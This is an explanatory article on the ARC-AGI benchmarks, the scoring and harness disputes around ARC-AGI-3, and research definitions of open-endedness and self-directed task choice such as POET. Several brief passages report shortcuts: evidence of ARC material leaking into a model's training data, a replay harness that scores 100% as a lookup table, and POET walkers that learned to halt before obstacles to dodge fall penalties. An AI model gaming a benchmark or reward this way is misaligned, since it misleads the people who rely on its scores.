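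$$\begin{bmatrix}0&2&0&0\\0&0&0&3\\0&0&0&0\\5&5&5&5\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&2&0&3\\5&5&5&5\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&5\\4&0&0&5\\0&0&0&5\\0&6&0&5\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&5\\0&0&4&5\\0&0&0&5\\0&0&6&5\end{bmatrix}$$

$$\begin{bmatrix}5&5&5&5\\0&0&0&0\\7&0&0&0\\0&0&8&0\end{bmatrix}\to\;?$$

The coloured cells slide towards the grey line until they touch it, so in the answer the 7 and the 8 move up to the second row. Someone who decided after the first pair that everything falls down would get this wrong. Real puzzles have rules such as completing a pattern or removing everything except the largest shape. Solving them requires only basic ideas about objects and geometry, not language or factual knowledge.

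The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so a table of stored answers is useless, and a few example pairs are far too little data for a system to learn the rule from scratch. People do well on these puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every one.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1, but its rules involve several steps or give symbols a meaning that the solver has to work out. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

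### How systems came to solve them

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by *program search*. People wrote a library of basic operations on grids, and the computer tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into its output. Combining "find the grey line" with "slide the other cells towards it" would solve the puzzle above. But the number of combinations grows very fast as programs get longer. With 100 operations, there are a million programs of three steps and ten billion of five. The system also depends on people having thought of the right operations, so much of its success comes from priors in Chollet's sense.

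The next big gain came in 2024, when *test-time training* raised the best score on the private puzzles to 53.5%. A system that uses this method trains further on each new puzzle before answering. It typically makes extra training examples by rotating the grids and swapping the colours in the example pairs, adjusts its parameters using these examples, answers, and then discards the adjustments. This is closer to learning a new skill than program search is, because no person has to supply the rule or a list of possible steps.

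People still contribute the knowledge that most rules hold after rotation. Turning the first pair in the example upside down puts the grey line at the top, where it is in the test.

The same method won on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, with a much lower score. A team from the chip company NVIDIA took a fairly small language model, trained it on artificially generated puzzles, and added test-time training. It solved 24% of the private puzzles, and ARC Prize put the cost at $0.20 per puzzle.

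In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen, working with an Austrian non-profit, the Fields Model Initiative, won the ARC Prize with a score of 91.25%. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the system used open-source AI and had no internet connection. Four teams passed the 85% required for the grand prize, which no one had won before.

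Commercial language models reached high scores by a different method. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which can try a rule and reject it before they answer, were the first to do well on ARC-AGI-1. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on it in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Results*, a page of model scores, lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Learning the format of a test

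A secret puzzle can be new to a model even when its format is entirely familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could bring this about by having a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions by program and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this produces millions of puzzles, which together may cover the possible rules so densely that few secret puzzles are really unfamiliar. The model would gain its skill from this data without having seen the secret puzzles.

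ARC Prize believes that this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers. The model's training data clearly included ARC material. The test does not show how much of the model's score was due to this, and a model could recognise the format and still have to work out each rule.

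Small specialised models are stronger evidence that ARC-AGI-1 does not require general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model that learned only from ARC data and can only transform grids. It has 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after roughly four hours of training and testing on a single chip.

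The same model solved only about 17% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which are harder. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that another model of about the same size, also trained from scratch, has since reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

Exams with new questions every year have a similar weakness. The problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad are new each summer, so no model can have memorised them, but decades of past papers show what they look like. In 2026, the Fields Model Initiative's language model FM-Pochi-32B did well enough on Olympiad problems to have earned a bronze medal. A result like this is evidence of generalisation within competition mathematics, but little evidence of how a model would do in a subject with no past papers.

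ARC Prize drew the lesson that held-out tasks should also differ in kind from the published ones. It designed its third test accordingly.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short games. Twenty-five are public demonstrations. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are used for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different rules.

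In cd82, one of the public games, the player rotates a bucket and pours paint from it to match a target picture. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* explains these rules, but players have to discover them. They see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells them what these actions do or how to win.

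A sensible player starts by trying each action once and watching what changes. After seeing the bucket turn and then where the paint lands, the player can guess that the bucket's direction matters, compare the result with the target, and plan the remaining moves. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. Random play must not beat a level more than once in 10,000 tries. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

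ARC Prize often states that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person would score lower. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists attempts and successes for each public game, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Eight of 11 people finished the game cd82, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. An AI system that completes every game therefore does better than most of the people in the study.

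### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. If a person needs $h$ actions for a level and the system needs $a$, the level score is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 would get 1%. In practice it would get nothing, because official runs stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count.

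Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15, and a system can't score more than the weighted share of the levels it completed. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. One that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed levels or completed them inefficiently, so the score isn't the share of games solved.

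At launch, $h$ was the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time players. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed $h$ to the median number of actions among players who completed the level, because one lucky run could distort the old baseline. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. The March scores in the first news reports use the old rules, and later scores use the new ones.

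The change made little difference to the launch models' scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.37% to 0.40%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and took the lead. Stronger models could only score the same or lower under the old rules.

### From below 1% to 100%

The best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A system that completed only the first, deliberately easy level of each five-level game as efficiently as a person would score 6.7%, so the models were failing even easy levels or wasting a great many moves on them. Progress was slow until the summer. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July, lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

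Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model rewrote games in algebraic notation, worked out equations for reflections, and solved five games no model had solved before.

From then on, most leading models have two scores, because ARC Prize began testing them with two harnesses. In the *Standard* harness, a model carries only its reply from one turn to the next, so it has to write down anything it will need later. The *Provider Adapter* also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses older material when the conversation gets long. The November and October results below combine ARC Prize's published scores with the Standard scores that Faisal reports from the foundation's 4 December announcement.

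| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model leads. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness but slightly behind it when both models keep their reasoning.

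### The dispute over fair conditions

OpenAI started a dispute over ARC-AGI-3 scores in July, when it reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings of its own API. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such company-specific settings so that models can compete on equal terms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

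Chollet then drew a distinction that allowed OpenAI's result. He ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer could use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less even, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

The gap between harnesses remained with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, where most runs cost considerably more.

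TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none" than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. It also objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

The second objection is right, but scores within each harness still rose sharply in under two months, from 7.8% to 62.7% in one and from 38.3% to 99.9% in the other. The headline's claim that the number came from the harness is much less convincing. The adapter contains no information about the games and could not play them. It only lets the model keep what it has worked out, so the rules and plans must have come from the model.

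This explanation fits an odd result in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. Perhaps, without hidden reasoning, the model reasoned in its visible replies, which the harness preserved.

Forgetting can greatly reduce an agent's performance in other tests too. *When the harness decides success* (2026), a study of the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, cites an experiment with simulated household tasks. In that experiment, agents succeeded 56.7% of the time with their full history and 22.0% of the time when the software simply deleted old parts of it.

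The Provider Adapter also seems closer to the conditions under which people played, since they kept their memories from one move to the next. Playing under the Standard harness is more like playing with amnesia and relying only on notes, so it measures note-taking as well as the ability to learn a game.

That is a reasonable thing to measure, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should cope with it. It is also the better basis for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment. But one fair set of conditions in which a model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it has the ability, and the adapter provides such conditions.

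### When people build the harness for the games

ARC Prize published a harness designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3 that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players. The harness is a lookup table and would fail on any other game, which is why ARC Prize never reports official scores on the public set.

Before launch, a team at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search its own history. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The Decoder describes tr87 as known and bp35 as unfamiliar. ARC Prize concludes that engineered harnesses do not carry over from games their designers have seen to new ones.

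The details in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper don't quite support this. It names three games that the harness builders worked with, and tr87 is not among them. If that list is complete, the harness carried over to one new game, tr87, and failed on another, bp35, which most people also failed to finish. These results show that the harness worked unevenly, but they don't show a clean contrast between familiar and unfamiliar games. They also show that even the models of early 2026 could play at least some of these games with the right support.

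Among other things, such harnesses give a model a way to check its own ideas. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares an early agent, which kept its memory as prose and had to condense 2,416 notes into 106, with a later version that also wrote the rules of a game as programs. Unlike prose notes, a program can be run on everything that has happened so far, and if it predicts something that did not occur, the agent knows that its rule is wrong.

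GPT-6 Astra used this kind of freedom well when ARC Prize tested it in a successor to the Duke harness. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together, because the people in its study had neither a notepad nor a computer to program.

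The competition allows harnesses of this kind if the whole system runs offline. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part in December 2026 with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.4 points behind. In an earlier round, Tufa Labs had entered a system called the Duck. According to ARC Prize, it uses a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. All three prize winners in the next round built on the Duck.

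These scores are evidence of generalisation to new games, because the games in the final were new to the systems and their developers. But the developers knew the grid, the controls and the style of the games, and could spend months preparing for them, so the scope of that generalisation is narrow in Chollet's terms.

### Do the results show an ability?

The best evidence of general ability in these tests is how little experience the models needed. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It had to learn the games as it played, and the baseline included only people who had completed the level. A player can't be this efficient by trying moves at random or searching through all of them.

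ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might finish the games but would need many more moves than people.

Astra's notes also look like those of a player who has understood the rules. It recorded the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the order of planned moves in a compact notation it made up for the game. One note, for example, gives a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. A model that merely recognised a familiar game wouldn't need to work out its controls in this way, although the notes alone don't show how much Astra had practised on similar games.

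The most serious reason for doubt is that any developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 after March 2026 and train on them, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the grid puzzles. ARC Prize wants its official scores to reflect only systems without special preparation, but it can't inspect commercial models' training data.

Unlike the earlier tests, this one consists mostly of secret games designed to differ from the public examples, so practice on imitations should help less. Such practice may still help a good deal by teaching habits that are useful in all the games, such as testing each control first. A model with enough of that practice would be broadly skilled at small grid games but might have no comparable skill elsewhere.

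The comparison with people is also less exact than it looks. Participants received $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer moves, and people can often press a key more quickly than they can think about what it might do. Some participants could probably have used fewer moves if they had tried.

People are also far cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid participants roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. The score leaves out everything a model learned in pretraining.

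These doubts limit what can be concluded from the results, but memorisation alone does not explain them. By late 2026 the leading models could work out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games in few moves and without further human help. That meets the definition of broad generalisation within games of this kind, but other evidence is needed to show whether the ability extends beyond them. Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the same mix of exploring, planning and remembering in two mathematical results of 2026, OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The link is plausible, but it rests on a resemblance between the activities, and no one has shown that training which improves one also improves the other.

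### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated and quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model had practically reached human level on it. ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, saying that the test has a narrow scope and a fixed format, that its games are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect), and that their rules and goals are closed, unlike those of the real world.

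In the spring, ARC Prize presented its data on human players as the "receipt" for its statement that general intelligence did not yet exist. In September, it did not accept success on the same games as proof that general intelligence existed. These positions are consistent, because learning simple games as well as a person may be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient for it. ARC Prize had not changed its standard either, since it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Its spring claim was weaker, because the later dispute showed that a low score can depend heavily on whether a model is allowed to remember its own reasoning.

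A kitchen differs from these games in all the ways that ARC Prize mentions. The coffee machine may jam on one try and work on the next, other people move things around, and no level ends when the task is complete. The games also differ from a kitchen in that a designer chose each level's winning condition in advance. A player of cd82 has to find out that the picture should match the target, and gets no credit for painting something else. The designers therefore describe the games too generously when they list "goal-setting", meaning that an agent has to decide for itself what to aim at, among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

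## What is open-endedness, and how does it differ from generalisation?

Researchers use "open-endedness" to mean three things: choosing what to aim at (which the designers of ARC-AGI-3 do for the player), handling entirely new tasks, and producing new things without end. People do all three, which may be why writers often treat them as one, but each can occur without the others.

Chollet uses "open-endedness" to mean the broadest form of generalisation. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces a similar use to 1969, when A. V. Reader argued that people can master an infinite range of tasks. A machine could therefore never prove its intelligence by matching people task by task, because the comparison would never finish.

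Researchers in *artificial life*, who build simulations of living and evolving things, use "open-endedness" to mean the endless production of novelty. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* contrasts Earth's biosphere, which has produced new forms for about four billion years, with Tierra and Avida, two simulations in which small programs copy themselves and compete. Both produced a rich variety of digital organisms at first, but new forms gradually stopped appearing. Evolution has no goals and doesn't set itself tasks, so this kind of open-endedness doesn't require an agent.

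In developmental robotics, which models robots on how children learn, open-endedness is usually associated with agents that set their own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such agents *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a description of a wanted outcome and a way to measure progress towards it. Engineers normally supply both, but an autotelic agent generates them itself. For example, a robot arm might set itself the goal of pushing a block to the edge of a table, then use its camera to check whether the block got there.

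An agent can also have partial control over which tasks it pursues. Sigaud and colleagues describe *teachable* agents, which can take suggestions from others about what to pursue, as a child might take up baking because a friend does. They also point out that an agent can choose its own goals without being open-ended, because it may keep choosing from the same short list.

### Why novelty is not enough

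A process can easily produce new things forever if "new" only means "different from before". Sigaud and colleagues call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something that observer considers new. They acknowledge that an agent that aims to count to ever higher numbers would be open-ended for an undemanding observer. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple system, built by Hintze, that endlessly produces new entities that are statistically much the same.

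More novelty can even come with less development. *TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a society of language-model agents that create artifacts. Two of the conditions with higher rates of novelty produced simpler artifacts, which scored 0.60 and 0.63 on a combined scale of complexity, compared with 0.68 in the core setup. The agents in these conditions produced noisier output and did not build on what came before.

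### A definition based on prediction

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gives a stricter definition. An observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts and tries to predict later ones. The artifacts can be anything, such as organisms or game strategies. In one example, the artifacts are a laboratory's published papers, and the observer is a research student elsewhere who reads them in order.

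Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's *loss*, meaning how wrong the prediction of artifact $T$ is when the observer has seen only the first $t$ artifacts. The stream is *novel* if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for every", $\exists$ means "there is", and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the artifacts. Novelty means that if the student stops reading at any point, then for every later paper there is a still later one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that reading more of the earlier papers always makes a given paper easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if its stream is both novel and learnable.

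Suppose the loss is $T-t$, the number of papers by which the student is behind. A student who has read 10 papers has a loss of 5 on the 15th and 10 on the 20th, and the loss keeps growing for later papers, so the stream is novel. If the student reads on to the 16th, the loss on the 20th falls from 10 to 4, so the stream is also learnable.

A lamp that alternates between red and green flashes is not open-ended. After a few flashes, an observer can predict all the rest without error, so no later flash is harder to predict than an earlier one.

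Random static on a television screen is learnable at first, because the viewer gradually finds out how often each shade appears. After that, the remaining error is the same for every future moment, so static isn't novel in this sense, although no two screens are alike. Now suppose that someone keeps switching the television to a random channel. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the earlier channels give no clue to the next one, so the stream isn't learnable. Hughes and colleagues allow that such a stream may be novel, but their formula requires the channels to keep getting harder to predict. If the channels came from a fixed list, the expected error would be the same for all distant moments, and the stream would be neither novel nor learnable.

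Biological evolution seems to meet both conditions. An observer who knew only single-celled life would have had trouble predicting a jellyfish and far more trouble predicting a whale. But a whale is much less surprising to someone who has seen fish and land mammals, because evolution modifies what already exists.

Hughes and colleagues' main example from AI is AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind that improved by playing against itself. The artifacts are the successive versions of the program during training. Their winning moves surprised expert players. People could do better against the program by studying how it played, but later versions found strategies that beat even people who had studied earlier ones.

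### Weaknesses of the definition

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering would find them surprising and instructive, and an alien with vastly more knowledge would find nothing new in them. Similarly, an average Go player would eventually stop learning from a self-improving program, while an oracle that knew perfect play would never be surprised by it.

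A stream can stop being open-ended without changing. Someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will eventually run out of memory. If they forget what a derivative is, they will find the article on the chain rule harder, so having read more articles no longer helps.

Hughes and colleagues reply that the claim becomes objective once the observer is fixed, and that researchers could test it by measuring how well people predict a system. This is a fair answer, but it means that researchers who call a system open-ended also need to specify the observer.

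No finite record can show that a system will produce novelty forever. Sigaud and colleagues remark that "we should wait forever" to find out. A finite record can't rule it out either, because the system only has to produce something more surprising eventually, however long that takes. Sigaud and colleagues suggest counting the new goals that an agent reaches and extrapolating the curve, but Tierra and Avida would probably have passed such a test early on.

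Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely* open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time limit, a more modest claim that is easier to support. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, showed new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. AlphaGo is also at most finitely open-ended, because Go has finitely many positions, which limits how well anyone can play it.

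The definition also doesn't require novelty to be valuable. An endless soap opera might qualify, because a viewer who stopped at episode 10 would find episode 500 harder to predict than episode 50, and watching the episodes in between would help. Hughes and colleagues account for interest through the choice of loss, since an observer can decide which features to predict. The research student, for example, can ignore a paper's font and attend to its methods. But being able to predict something doesn't make it valuable, and they acknowledge that an open-ended system might produce obscure theorems or useless proteins.

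In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They look instead at how much an agent has to know about an environment to earn a given reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward in a way that requires useful information at a steady rate. A choice between eight slot machines isn't open-ended, because three bits of information are enough to identify the best one, however long the agent plays.

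Their example of an open-ended environment amounts to a panel with infinitely many switches, each of which adds an unknown amount to the reward or subtracts one. Only about one switch in six adds anything, so an agent that turns on switches blindly will lose. An agent's reward can keep growing only if the agent keeps finding more switches worth turning on. This definition captures improvement, which Hughes and colleagues' definition misses, but only improvement towards a reward that somebody has already specified, so it can't show whether an agent has chosen its aims well.

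### Generalisation without task choice, and the reverse

If the artifacts are the tasks that a system takes on, Hughes and colleagues' definition describes an agent that keeps moving on to tasks which are new and which its earlier ones help to explain. This is the open-endedness that marks a general ability, provided that the agent chooses the tasks itself. Generalisation does not depend on who chose the tasks, so all four combinations are possible:

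| | Other people set the tasks | The system chooses its own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalises broadly** | A household robot that can do any chore on request but otherwise stands idle | A person who learns to make coffee and then takes up baking |
| **Does not generalise broadly** | The cat-and-dog classifier | A robot arm that picks its own targets on one table but has to practise each from scratch |

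Robots like the one in the last cell have existed. Colas and colleagues report that most early robots that explored by setting their own goals relied on stored pairs of behaviours and outcomes, and that these methods often generalised poorly.

Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended but not general, and the language models of 2024 general but not open-ended. They argue that because those models were trained on fixed datasets, an observer who had learned everything in the data would eventually find nothing new in the output. No human could learn that much, and Hughes and colleagues accept that a model might count as open-ended if it were retrained or given new material in a prompt.

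AlphaGo also shows that a system can keep producing novelty without choosing its own goals, since its only goal was to win at Go. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, adopts Hughes and colleagues' definition but also describes open-ended AI as working without an explicit goal. That description would exclude AlphaGo, so the paper uses "open-ended" in two senses that are better kept separate.

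Working out the hidden goal of an ARC-AGI-3 game isn't choosing a task either, because the designer has already set the goal. Players choose intermediate aims, such as testing a control before making a plan, but these are useful only as steps towards that goal.

Chollet's measure of intelligence leaves out task choice as well, because the evaluator sets the tasks. A learner can influence what practice it gets within a task, but not which task it faces. Chollet assumes the learner aims for a high score and says he does "not attempt to model why". Even a perfect result on his measure would therefore not show what a system would do if nobody gave it a task.

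### Why the two may still be connected

Generalisation and task choice could still support each other in practice. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes how people are adapted to an open-ended world, both by exploring new possibilities out of curiosity and by building new models of cause and effect on the spot in unfamiliar situations.

Choosing useful tasks may itself require some generalisation. An agent that only looks for surprises can get stuck in front of the randomly switching television, which will keep surprising it without teaching it anything. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes a successful agent as one that ignores what is random or out of reach and uses its existing skills as stepping stones to new ones. To ignore a task without first wasting time on it, the agent has to use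 its experience of other tasks to judge whether it could learn this one. Someone who bakes bread can guess that they could learn to make croissants but not to predict lottery numbers.

An agent would need less foresight if it tried every task briefly and dropped those on which it made no progress. That might work for a robot arm at a table, but in a world with countless possible tasks, the agent would spend nearly all its time on tasks it couldn't learn.

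Practice on self-chosen tasks may produce generalisation. Chollet notes that children, often out of curiosity, play games and pick up knowledge with no apparent use at the time, and that this prepares them for later situations. A ten-year-old who had learned only how to get as many sweets as possible would cope badly with anything else. This fits Chollet's argument that the shortest program for past situations may leave out information that becomes useful later.

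Experiments with AdA offer some support. Hughes and colleagues report that the agent could handle a wider range of environments when its developers trained it on more tasks. But the training process selected those tasks for their learning value, so the result is evidence that variety helps, not that an agent benefits from choosing its own tasks.

Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. They think a fixed dataset is unlikely to teach a system how to make discoveries, because people seldom record in full how ideas and inventions came about. In their view, a system has to form hypotheses, test them and build on the results. This is a good reason for systems to learn from their own experiments, but a weaker reason for letting them choose the questions, because people could assign those.

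In 2018, Emilio Cartoni and Gianluca Baldassarre proposed a test, described by Sigaud and colleagues, that comes closer to settling whether self-chosen practice helps. An agent first spends a very long time in an environment with no goals, rewards or guidance. Testers then give it tasks from the same environment that it did not know about in advance, and its score shows how useful its practice was. Sigaud and colleagues caution that this doesn't measure open-endedness itself. To find out whether the choice of tasks made the difference, testers would need to compare the agent with others that had practised for just as long on goals picked at random or assigned by people. They would also need tasks from other environments, since an agent that has thoroughly explored one kitchen may still do badly in another.

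## How can a system be made to choose its own tasks?

Suppose a household robot is left in a kitchen overnight to practise tasks of its own choosing. It learns nothing from opening a drawer it can already open, or from trying to juggle eggs when every attempt fails and the failures give no information about what to do differently. It could learn countless tasks of intermediate difficulty, but most of them are pointless. By morning it might be able to stack the cups by colour, height or weight and still be no better at making coffee.

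A program can detect tasks that are too easy or too hard by measuring how often the learner succeeds and whether it improves. Pointless tasks are harder to detect, because the value of a task depends on what people want and on what it will make possible later.

### Rewarding learning progress

Research on artificial curiosity deals with task difficulty by rewarding *learning progress*, the change in a learner's success rate on a task. Suppose that in one day a robot improves from 98% to 99% at opening drawers and from 20% to 35% at stacking cups, but stays at 0% for juggling eggs and 50% for guessing coin tosses. If it always practises the task with the largest gain, it will stack cups until it stops improving and then move on. It will ignore the coin tosses, even though they remain unpredictable, because its guesses don't improve.

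*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) cites Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, a method in which one program, the teacher, gives another program, the student, whichever sub-task the student is improving at fastest.

Measuring progress takes many attempts. If the robot stacks cups 20 times a day, a rise from 4 successes to 7 has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, nearly as large as the 15-point rise. Reducing the error to 3 points would take about 430 attempts a day. A flat curve is also ambiguous, since the robot may make no progress at juggling either because the task is impossible or because it requires a skill the robot will learn later. Learning progress also gives no reason to prefer making coffee to sorting cups by weight.

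### Developing tasks and agents together

Wang and colleagues' own system, POET, creates its tasks instead of picking them from a list. Each task is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

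1. It makes new courses by slightly changing existing ones, for instance by widening the gaps. It only does this with courses on which the walker already scores at least 200.
2. It discards a new course if the walker it starts with scores below 50 or above 300 there. Among the rest, it favours courses that differ most from earlier ones.
3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. It tries out walkers on each other's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor takes over.

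The last step can replace a walker that has learned a poor way of moving. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to move in a crouch. POET made a version of the course with small stumps, and the walker there eventually learned to stand up and jump over them. POET then transferred this upright walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. About half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts in each run succeeded. Without transfers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

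Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved. On three of these courses, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the pass mark of 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. Training walkers on a gradual series of courses, from flat ground to the target, worked better. With the same computing budget as POET, this method often solved courses in the easiest of three categories, but not those in the harder two.

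This comparison favours POET because POET had already solved all the target courses. The comparison shows that POET can reach some courses that direct training can't, but not that it would do better on a course chosen by someone else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target.

POET creates the courses and decides where each walker trains, so the walkers do not choose anything themselves. Each walker specialises, so POET can produce a wide range of skills without producing one agent that has them all. The researchers set maximum sizes for the obstacles and gave every walker the same body, which limits how hard the courses can get. Hughes and colleagues expect POET's novelty to level off once its agents can cross every possible terrain. *Enhanced POET*, a 2020 follow-up, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation.

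### Choosing tasks by regret

POET's cut-offs of 50 and 300 are a crude way to find tasks of the right difficulty. Another way is to measure *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a task and the learner's score. If the best possible score in a maze is 90 and the learner gets 30, its regret is 60. A maze that the learner already solves perfectly has no regret, and neither does a maze with no exit, because no learner could score higher. A program that generates tasks with high regret therefore avoids tasks that are too easy or impossible.

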